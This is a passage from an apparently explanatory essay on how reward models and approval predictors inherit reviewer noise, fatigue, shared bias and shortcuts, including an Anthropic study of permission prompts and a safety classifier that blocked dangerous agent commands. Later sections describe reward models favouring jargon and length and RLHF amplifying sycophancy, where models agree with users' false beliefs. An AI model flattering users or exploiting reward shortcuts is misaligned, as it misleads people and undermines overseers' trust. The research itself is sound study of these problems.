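Organisations can also reduce random error by averaging several people's judgments. When Goldberg averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. A model fitted to the average ratings did slightly worse than the average itself, at 0.33.

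Suppose a reviewer's score for an item is the score it deserves plus three independent errors: a bias that all reviewers share, a bias peculiar to this reviewer, and a random error. If n reviewers score the item, the typical error of their average is

√(shared² + (personal² + random²) / n).

Suppose the shared bias is typically 1 point and the other two errors are typically 2 points each. One reviewer is then typically off by 3 points. A perfect model of that reviewer removes only the random error and is off by 2.2. The average of 29 reviewers is off by 1.13, and a perfect model of that average is off by 1.07, so modelling the average adds little. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the error below 1. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who wrote in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of their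 judgements will reproduce it.

A decision record usually holds one reviewer's verdict per item, but a model trained on many reviewers' decisions partly averages their verdicts, provided that similar items went to different people. If the model outputs the likelier decision, it follows the majority of the group. Suppose two reviewers in five always refuse a certain kind of good request and the other three always approve it. The model then approves every such request. If three in five refuse, it refuses them all, and applicants lose the chance of being assigned one of the two fair reviewers.

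### Agreement between experts as evidence

If reviewers make different random errors, a decision that nearly all of them agree on seems likely to be right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) used this idea to fill gaps in outcome data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, and only for those reports do the county's data show whether a child was later placed outside the home.

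The method first trains a model on the workers' decisions. Where the model gives a report less than a 5% chance of investigation, the method assumes the workers are right and records "no placement" as an observed outcome. It then trains a second model on both the observed and the filled-in outcomes. On data from 83,311 referrals this made almost no difference, because few reports fell below the 5% threshold. It helped much more on partly artificial data, but there the researchers had set the outcomes so that the workers' confident decisions were correct. That experiment shows that the method works when such decisions are correct, but it cannot show how often they are.

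A confident prediction may also reflect one person's habits, for instance if a single worker takes most of the night calls. To account for this, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimated how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. They trusted only predictions that did not depend on one or a few people. According to the paper, the resulting model was significantly more precise on high-risk cases that experts recognised but the placement data did not capture.

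Both papers acknowledge that this fails when experts agree because they share a bias or a false belief. The 2018 paper leaves the problem to future work. The 2021 paper says that observed data alone cannot show whether experts who agree are correct, unless we assume they were aiming only at the recorded outcome. It suggests checking whether the consistent decisions affect demographic groups differently, which would be a warning sign but not proof.

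Suppose every reviewer at the software company distrusts contractors from one agency and refuses 97% of their requests. Predicted approval is then 3%, so the 2018 method would record all of these requests as bad, including the many that would have turned out well. The check for dependence on one person would not help, because all the reviewers share the bias. The same filling-in of zeros lowered contractors' scores in the earlier example, but here it happens only when refusals are nearly unanimous. A milder bias, such as refusing 30% of contractors, would not reach the cut-off, so the method is most exposed to the strongest shared biases.

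A single reviewer's consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. In Goldberg's data, how closely a psychologist followed a fixed policy was unrelated to the psychologist's accuracy.

### What the reviewer knew and nobody recorded

A model can only use what the record contains. If a reviewer based a decision on something unrecorded, such as a contractor's explanation on the phone or a child's voice on a hotline call, the model has to treat the effect of that reason as noise.

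Whether the loss matters depends on how erratic the reviewer is. Suppose 1,000 requests look alike on paper and 150 of them are bad. The reviewer catches 100 of the bad ones through phone calls, but also refuses some good requests at random. A predictor that outputs the likelier decision approves all 1,000 and makes 150 mistakes. The reviewer makes 50 mistakes by approving bad requests, plus one for each good request refused. The predictor makes fewer mistakes only if the reviewer refuses more than 100 of the 850 good requests, or about 12%. If a leak from a wrong approval does more harm than a delay from a wrong refusal, the reviewer can exceed that rate and still be the better choice.

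The bail study found that inconsistency hurt judges' decisions more than private information helped them, but other settings may differ. In tasks with more than three relevant facts, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's judgments had a correlation with the outcome of 0.62 when they had to find or infer the facts themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. When people gathered their own facts, more of their accuracy also came from something the researchers' models left out. Supplying every fact took away the part of the job that people do well. A reviewer who can open a ticket or make a phone call resembles the people who gathered their own facts.

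One remedy is to have reviewers record what they notice as well as what they decide. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted specific features and then rated the overall severity. A statistical model built on the features the doctors had noted predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

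## Fatigue, queue order and time pressure in the decision record

A model averages out the effects of a reviewer's fatigue only if the reviewer is rarely tired and fatigue affects every kind of request equally. But a reviewer with a long queue may be tired for half of it, and the requests at the end may come from the same office every day. The harm depends on how much fatigue changes people's decisions, and the evidence on that is weaker than its reputation suggests.

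### Parole judges and telephone nurses

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) divided each day into three sessions, separated by the judges' two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell gradually from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, and returned to about 65% after a break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). The usual interpretation is that tired judges fall back on the easiest and safest ruling, leaving the prisoner where he is.

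Critics soon offered other explanations. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard wrote to the same journal that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last. The original researchers replied that the pattern remained when they allowed for this. Andreas Glöckner's later simulations showed that good time management could produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with a run of short refusals.

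Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) write in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that most of the criticism concerned the size of the effect. They add that an unpublished replication found a weaker effect and that later studies of judges have had mixed results.

The dispute matters to anyone who trains a model on such a record. Under any of these explanations, the record shows more refusals late in the session. Many of those refusals were mistakes if the judges were tired, but if weaker cases came last, many were correct and a developer who changed them would add errors.

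Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, define decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. The easier decision depends on the job, so while a parole judge's is to refuse, a family doctor's may be to prescribe, because a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the appointment. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites earlier findings that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* summarises a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb.

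Andersson and colleagues object that the fatigue explanation is too easy to confirm, because researchers can attribute almost any trend over a day to fatigue once they have seen it. Few of these studies committed in advance to a direction or a method of analysis. To avoid this problem, Andersson and colleagues had a journal accept their plan before they ran the main analysis.

Researchers studied nurses on 1177 direct, a Swedish telephone service, who rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. Callers reach whichever nurse is free, so nurses can't save the easy cases for the end of a shift. The researchers compared nurses at the end of a morning shift with nurses at the start of an afternoon shift, during the hours when both were working. They also compared calls before and after a break. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating,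 and would rate calls as more urgent on average, since sending a caller to hospital is safer than asking more questions.

Neither prediction held. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This kind of comparison is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones, and Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain jobs, may exist. A nurse also has to listen to each caller, which may hold attention better than a stream of similar pop-up windows. But the result is a good reason not to assume that every reviewer's decisions are unreliable at the end of a shift.

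The order of cases can affect decisions even when nobody is tired. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had just approved the previous one. Loan officers and baseball umpires showed similar patterns. The researchers favor the explanation that people underestimate how often streaks happen by chance, so after several approvals a rejection seems due.

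This error does little damage to a predictor. If requests arrive in random order, every kind of request is equally likely to follow an approval, so the effect is the same for all of them. Even a very unlucky order changes little. Suppose requests from contractors and employees alternate at the software company, where the reviewer approves 90% of employees' requests and 70% of contractors'. Contractors' requests then follow an approval 20 percentage points more often than employees' requests do. An effect of 3.3 points would add about 0.7 points to the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

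### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's study of permission prompts, published in August 2026, is much closer to the kind of record used to train an approval predictor. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

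Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the low early rate is the bigger problem for a decision record. If all the testers had blocked the command at the early rate, about 874 would still have approved it, compared with the 910 who did, so the decline accounts for only about 4% of the misses. A company that discarded every late decision would still have a record in which about 83% of dangerous commands were approved.

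The decline may not be an effect of time. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been quicker or more trusting from the start. If the decline does occur within individual testers, it may come from the low-prevalence effect, not fatigue. A break would help a tired tester, but it might do nothing for one who has learned that the prompts are nearly always safe.

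The study also has a commercial purpose. Anthropic published it to explain why "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, was replacing permission prompts as the default for many customers. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than real users. Real users do approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count, though most prompts are probably for safe commands. They reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The difference suggests that users don't approve everything they see, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

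The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate stayed the same regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and it allowed six that they blocked. Anthropic describes the classifier as a check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and does not say it was trained on users' approvals. These results are therefore not evidence about approval predictors. A predictor trained on the testers' own decisions would be just as steady, but it would approve all of these commands if it output the more likely decision for each.

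Anthropic reports that some 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a developer counts every command that later runs under such a setting as a separate approval, one careless click at the end of a long day can add hundreds of approvals to the record.

### Traces of tiredness in labels and notes

A developer could remove tired decisions if they looked different from careful ones. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in the work of three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students labelled most tweets as positive, negative or neutral, working through seven batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale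 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The students also gave the same label more times in a row as they went on. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But runs also happen by chance. If labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 with the finished dataset's proportions (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), and about 1.85 in a batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets. The runs could therefore have grown only because the later tweets were more alike.

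Speed was a poor sign of carelessness. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, with the biggest drop between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply later, after the pace had levelled off. The students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about, so discarding the fastest decisions would not have helped.

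The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches were spread over more days, perhaps because of end-of-term deadlines, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from the effect of being late in the project. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were talking to each other, although the design called for independent work.

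A randomised experiment gives better evidence that the arrangement of a task affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 online workers to one of five layouts for judging whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Workers who judged a batch of up to 50 tweets for offensive language, then the same batch for hate speech, found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets, compared with 54.4% for workers who did the reverse. The share labelled as hate speech also fell slightly when that question came second, from 33.5% to 31.8%. When both questions were on one screen, which takes the fewest clicks, workers reported less of each than in any other layout.

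Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on the labels from each layout, and the models made different predictions about the same tweets. However, the models did not predict labels from their own layout better than labels from the others, so the experiment doesn't show that each model simply learned the habits of its own workers. Kern and colleagues offer fatigue only as a possible explanation for the results from the second batch of questions.

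Tiredness may also show in what reviewers write. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, analysed notes that 60 doctors wrote about 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department. They trained a model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. The model used features such as length, reading level, word choice, and how easily a language model could predict the next word. Given one note of each kind, it picked the overworked doctor's note about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

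That is weak as a test of workload, but the researchers wanted to measure tiredness, which also depends on things like sleep. In support of this, the model gave higher scores to notes written overnight or after a doctor had seen many patients, although it was not trained on either fact.

The team published a later version in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In that version, higher fatigue scores were associated with a 19% drop in the share of heart-attack tests that found a heart attack, according to the University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?* A low share means that doctors are testing the wrong patients. The 2023 version found an 18% drop for each standard deviation of the score, but that result was based on 1,017 tests and only just reached statistical significance. The number of days a doctor had worked showed no such relationship.

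Two other results make it doubtful that the score measures only fatigue. Notes written by a language model, which can't be tired, scored 74% higher than doctors' notes. Language models write predictable text, and predictability is one of the main things the score measures. Notes about Black and Hispanic patients also scored higher than notes about white patients, by 12% and 21% in the 2023 version, although their doctors had not worked more days that week. Hsu and colleagues consider this a possible sign of unequal care. A doctor who is less engaged with some patients could write about them in the same generic way as a tired doctor. Correcting for shifts or hours would not remove that difference, because it depends on the patient.

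### How tired decisions reach a model

Suppose the reviewer at the software company misses a certain fault 40% of the time when fresh and 80% of the time when tired. If the reviewer made half of the recorded decisions while tired, the overall miss rate is 60%. If the reviewer made a fifth of them while tired, it is 48%. A predictor that outputs the more likely decision misses every such fault in the first case and catches every one in the second, even though only the share of decisions made while tired has changed.

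If q is the share of decisions made while tired, then

overall miss rate = fresh miss rate + q × (tired miss rate − fresh miss rate).

In the example this equals 0.4 + 0.4q, which exceeds one half when q is above 25%. The prediction can flip only if the reviewer misses the fault less than half the time when fresh and more than half the time when tired. The table compares the example with the approximate rates from Anthropic's study and with an easier fault.

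| Fault | Missed when fresh | Missed when tired | Overall, half tired | Overall, a fifth tired | Likelier decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 40% | 80% | 60% | 48% | Approve if half are tired, reject if a fifth are |
| Dangerous commands in Anthropic's study | 83% | 95% | 89% | 85% | Approve in both cases |
| An easier fault | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% | Reject in both cases |

Fatigue does the most harm on moderately difficult faults. The model corrects a tired reviewer's mistakes on easy faults, and it would have learned to approve very hard ones even if the reviewer had been rested.

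Fatigue can change more of a predictor's decisions when the threshold is different. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of ordinary requests when fresh but only 60% when tired, because a refusal needs no further checking. If half the decisions are made when tired, and these are spread evenly across requests, every ordinary request gets a score of 75%. The order of the scores doesn't change, but a company that approves scores above 80% will refuse all ordinary requests, whereas it would have approved them all if the predictor had learned only from fresh decisions.

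Pairwise choices can suffer less from this kind of fatigue. In the earlier reward model example, raters preferred one answer 73% of the time, which gave it a one-point lead. If half of the choices come from tired raters who pick at random, the preference falls to about 62% and the lead to 0.47 points, but the better answer still scores higher. If tired raters instead pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, their errors consistently favor longer answers and can reverse the order.

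Fatigue causes a more serious problem when the reviewer is tired more often for some kinds of items than for others. Suppose the same reviewer handles requests from London and Singapore and treats the two offices alike, approving 90% when fresh and 60% when tired. The reviewer is tired for 20% of London's requests but, because of the time difference, for 80% of Singapore's. The predictor learns an approval rate of 84% for London and 66% for Singapore. With an approval threshold of 80%, it approves every request from London and refuses every request from Singapore.

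The size of the gap is the difference in exposure to tiredness multiplied by the effect of tiredness: 0.6 × 30 points = 18 points. In symbols, let T = 1 if the reviewer was tired and T = 0 if not. Then

Pr(D = 1 | x) = Pr(D = 1 | x, T = 0) × Pr(T = 0 | x) + Pr(D = 1 | x, T = 1) × Pr(T = 1 | x).

If Pr(T = 1 | x) is the same for all items, fatigue doesn't create a gap between items that the reviewer treats alike. If it differs between items, errors that are random from the reviewer's point of view become a consistent bias against Singapore that nothing in the reviewer's attitude would explain.

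Time pressure can work the same way, for instance if one department always sends its requests an hour before a deadline. It may also bring out biases that a reviewer otherwise controls, as it seemed to in the lab experiment that accompanied the Facebook audit. A rushed reviewer might then be too harsh, especially to contractors, and the model would learn a mixture of the reviewer's rushed and unhurried attitudes.

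### When many raters share the same state

Developers of reward models collect choices from many raters, partly to limit the effect of any one rater's bad day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that using many raters may fail to do this because they often work under the same conditions. A few outside companies supply much of the workforce, and their staff may share schedules, rules and workloads. Some of the work also involves violent or distressing material. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no results.

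Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under long strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user at once, agree without conditions and delay any practical advice. A reward model trained on the raters' choices would then give such answers higher scores. They base this on psychological theories about how people judge when distressed, and on reports of strain among content moderators. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbots' answers.

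Let f be the share of choices that raters make while strained, and let δ be how much strain raises their chance of picking a certain kind of answer, such as a comforting one. The recorded preference for that answer rises by f × δ. If a fifth of the choices come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The comforting answer then leads by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12 points, in the reward model's scores. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or δ.

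Adding raters who work under the same conditions doesn't remove the 3-point shift. It also adds less information than adding independent raters would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Those 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the size of the shift harder to estimate, but it doesn't cause the shift, which would remain after averaging even if the raters never influenced each other.

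Testing a reward model on held-out choices would not reveal the problem. If raters were also under strain when they made those choices, a model that has learned the effects of strain will score higher on the test.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose two kinds of audit. In one, a company that holds the original records could use the timestamps to reconstruct each rater's sessions and estimate how much distressing material the rater had recently seen. Signs of a shared state would include preferences that drift during a session, or that change for many raters at once when the flow of sensitive material changes. The hypothesis would lose support if the drift disappeared after allowing for prompt topic, language model version and changes in the instructions to raters.

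For outsiders, who can examine only the finished model, the paper proposes a test with 200 prompts: 50 about grief, abuse or traumatic loss; 50 about loneliness; 50 neutral questions; and 50 on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Researchers would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure, for example, how early comfort appears and how much of it there is compared with practical advice. The comforting style should be concentrated in answers to distressed users if strained raters shaped the model, but more common everywhere if training just made the model warmer.

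That comparison cannot identify the cause, because the answers would look the same if a company had deliberately trained its model to comfort distressed users. The planned pilot study compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model, but another language model, GPT-4o, rated the new answers used in Tulu's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the pilot can therefore test whether the measurements work, but not whether human strain affects a model. A direct test would require raters' own histories or an experiment that varied their working conditions.

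### Recording the queue

Most of these problems are easier to fix if a company stores each decision with its time, its position in the session, the time since the reviewer's last break and the previous decision. This usually costs little. Abdulmumin and colleagues could examine the decline in agreement only because their software had saved the time of every label.

With this information, a developer can train the predictor with queue position as a feature, then set the position to "start of session" for every new request. The model then estimates Pr(D = 1 | x, T = 0), the probability that the reviewer would approve the request when fresh. In the example of the two offices, both would score 90%. If the developer instead entered each new request's actual position, the predictor would reproduce the effect of the reviewer's tiredness and refuse more requests in the evening.

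The method needs some decisions made while the reviewer was fresh for every kind of item. In the example, the reviewer is fresh for a fifth of Singapore's requests, and the model can learn from those. If all of Singapore's requests arrived late, the record would hold no such decisions about them, and the developer would have to assume that tiredness affects decisions about both offices' requests equally.

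Queue position can also reflect things other than tiredness, such as urgency if urgent requests go to the front and are approved early for that reason. Andersson and colleagues similarly decided against comparing times of day because patients who call at night may be sicker. A company with several reviewers could use their solution and compare reviewers working at the same hour who started at different times.

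A simpler precaution is to shuffle the queue so that no office or department always comes last. Reviewer fatigue then no longer falls consistently on the same kinds of requests, although it still shifts the overall approval rate. Urgent requests limit how much a company can shuffle, as do time zones in a small team, where requests from Singapore may have to wait until a reviewer in London starts work.

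To measure how fatigue affects a particular reviewer, a company can show them the same request early in one session and late in another, with enough time between for them to forget it. It can also give each reviewer several requests with known faults, placed at random positions. Unlike Anthropic's study, this would compare people with themselves. If a reviewer misses more faults late in a session, the company could test whether breaks help, since a reviewer who has merely grown used to approving may need something else, such as more frequent practice with real faults.

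Giving late decisions less weight can help with faults that are moderately hard to spot. In the example with miss rates of 40% and 80%, suppose the record holds 500 fresh and 500 tired decisions on requests with the fault. Keeping all the fresh decisions and at most 166 tired ones brings the tired share below 25%, and the predictor learns to reject these requests. This would not help with a record like the Anthropic testers', in which even the fresh decisions are mostly wrong.

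Older records often lack reliable times, so a developer might estimate reviewers' tiredness from their written comments, as Hsu and colleagues did with doctors' notes. The developer might then discard decisions with high fatigue scores. In Hsu and colleagues' data, this would have removed notes about Black and Hispanic patients more often than notes about white patients, leaving the model with fewer examples of patients whom the doctors may already have been treating worse.

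## Biases that training and use add or enlarge

An approval predictor can have biases that its reviewer never had. Some arise when the model fits the decision record, and others come from the language model the developer starts from. A bias can also grow after training, when developers train another system to get high predicted approval, or when the predictor's advice influences the decisions it later learns from.

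### Shortcuts

Suppose the reviewer at the software company approves every request with a sound reason and no others, whatever the length of the explanation. Of 1,000 requests, 500 have a sound reason. People with a sound reason usually have more to write, so 80% of the sound requests come with a long explanation, compared with 30% of the unsound ones. The reviewer therefore approves 400 of the 550 long requests (73%) and 100 of the 450 short ones (22%).

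A model that can count words but can't judge reasons will learn these two rates. With a threshold of 50%, it approves 150 unsound requests and refuses 100 sound ones, although the reviewer made no mistakes. The model is using length as a shortcut, a surface feature that takes the place of the quality it is meant to judge. The shortcut works only while length and soundness are correlated. If employees notice that long explanations are approved, they will all write them, and the model will approve everything.

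Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for five possible shortcuts: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of it. In the paper's example of jargon, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can change other things by accident, so they had the language model rewrite the altered answer to undo the change, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

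The reward models' rankings differed from the majority's on an average of 39.4% of these pairs. The rate was more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% for structure.

In the paper's altered pairs, which differ mainly in structure, the reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the models' training data, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. But the answers in those pairs could also differ in quality for other reasons, so the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% does not show that the models exaggerated people's preference for structure.

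Jargon is a better example of a bias that training adds. In the training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because people who know a subject use its terms. On the altered pairs, where the jargon came with no extra knowledge, the models favoured it much more often than people did. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the models' (+0.36).

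Part of the apparent strength of the models' preference for jargon comes from how Bharadwaj and colleagues measured it. They recorded which answer scored higher, but not by how much. A model that had learned the raters' slight preference exactly would still favour jargon whenever two answers were otherwise equal, as with the formal answers in the earlier example.

### Exceptions that a model memorises

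A model can rely on a shortcut and still reproduce most of the decisions in its own record, because it can memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. For each pair of answers, 20 of the subsets included it and five left it out. They defined memorisation as

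(average probability of the person's choice, with the pair in training) − (average probability of that choice, with the pair left out).

Suppose a model gives the reviewer's choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair. If it gives 0.93 when trained without the pair, it has learned something general. If it gives 0.30, it has mostly memorised the pair.

The researchers did this with PRISM, the scored chatbot answers in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, and a larger dataset called Community. The models tended to predict people's choices without training on the pair when people had chosen the longer or more complex answer, or the one that did what the user asked. They tended to need the pair in their training data to predict the choice of a short answer or a refusal. For new pairs, they defaulted to rewarding length and compliance.

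The reward models also memorised details of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two answers being compared. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular language models, and they memorised cases where a less popular one won. In Community, they memorised the choices of less educated participants, whom the dataset's creators had recruited almost entirely in a second round. Neither detail would help a reward model judge answers from other language models or other people.

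Verhoeven and colleagues also found that memorisation was greatest for pairs in which the person strongly preferred one answer. They consider this a waste, since a good model would learn general rules for easy cases and memorise the difficult ones. Their results are associations and don't prove what causes memorisation, and five models per pair is few for estimating how a model does without training on that pair. But a less extensive test with a larger model led to the same conclusions. They recommend testing reward models on groups of users or language models that the training data left out, because a shortcut that works throughout one dataset will raise a model's score on any test drawn from that dataset.

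### Two repairs for shortcuts

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by retraining on altered pairs of answers, which can also be used to audit a model. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. The new pairs train the model to prefer the answer without the feature. The researchers mixed these with ordinary pairs so that the model wouldn't train only on artificial examples.

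Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Results differed greatly between the features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people after retraining |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

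Retraining made the models worse on structure and sycophancy, the two features they had not favoured too much before. They had preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, but the new pairs taught them to score both kinds of answer lower. A developer should therefore compare the model's preferences with people's before adding such pairs, and leave out features that people like at least as much as the model does.

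A second method changes the reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, start from the list of numbers, h, that a reward model computes for an answer just before it produces the score. To correct for length, they average these lists over long correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to have length 1, is a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then replace h with

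h − (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far the answer lies in that direction. The score no longer depends on that component.

They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. The oldest model strongly favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones favoured shorter answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove length bias and seem to have overcorrected, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with structure. Removing the wordiness direction reduced both biases.

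The researchers also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to each new prompt. For general requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction therefore removes most of a fairly weak bias with little loss of accuracy, but it does not make the models much better at judging answers.

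The method also reduced the models' bias against admitting doubt. Before the correction, their accuracy at picking a correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when the answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure". Afterwards, they preferred direct answers mainly on questions they could judge correctly.

### Biases from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model can inherit a bias from its base model, the language model that developers build it from, even if no rater introduced that bias.

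Researchers studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the scores of words from two lists that psychologists use. One covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, with words like "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, meaning relationships with others, with words like "love" and "friends". The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher than the Llama models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect what each model treats as good.

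One developer trained two reward models on the same human choices, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The difference can't come from the raters, because both models learned from the same ones. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Gemma and Llama language models, before they were trained on preferences.

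The contrast between the Llama and Gemma models is moderate. On average, the Llama models' ten highest-scoring words still included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3). The Gemma models' top ten had five communion words and no agency words.

To see whether more data would remove the gap, the researchers trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000 or more from another collection, it mostly disappeared. But a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 preferences. A pair of reward models from other developers showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

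Such biases may persist because the preference data contain few comparisons that involve them. If few raters had to choose between an answer about freedom and one about love, training would have done little to change the original scores. The base model then has the same role as the engineer's initial weight in the earlier payroll example.

The study mainly covers one-word answers, and it did not test how much the difference affects a language model trained with these reward models. But it gives developers a simple way to look for biases that the reviewer did not cause. They can train two predictors from different base models on the same record and compare their scores. If the scores differ for some kind of item, the record alone can't be the reason. If the scores agree, both predictors may still share a bias that their base models learned from similar text.

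### How training turns a slight preference into flattery

A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the language model trained with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for answers that agree with a user's false belief. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does. The language model can agree or correct them.

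1. Raters compare agreeing answers with correcting ones and choose the agreeing one 55 times in 100.
2. The reward model fits these choices by scoring agreeing answers ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20 points, higher.
3. Training multiplies the probability of each answer y by exp(β × r(y)), where r(y) is its score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β represents how hard training pushes for a high score, compared with how strongly it keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.
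4. The odds of an agreeing answer therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.20 × β), and this factor has no upper limit as β rises.

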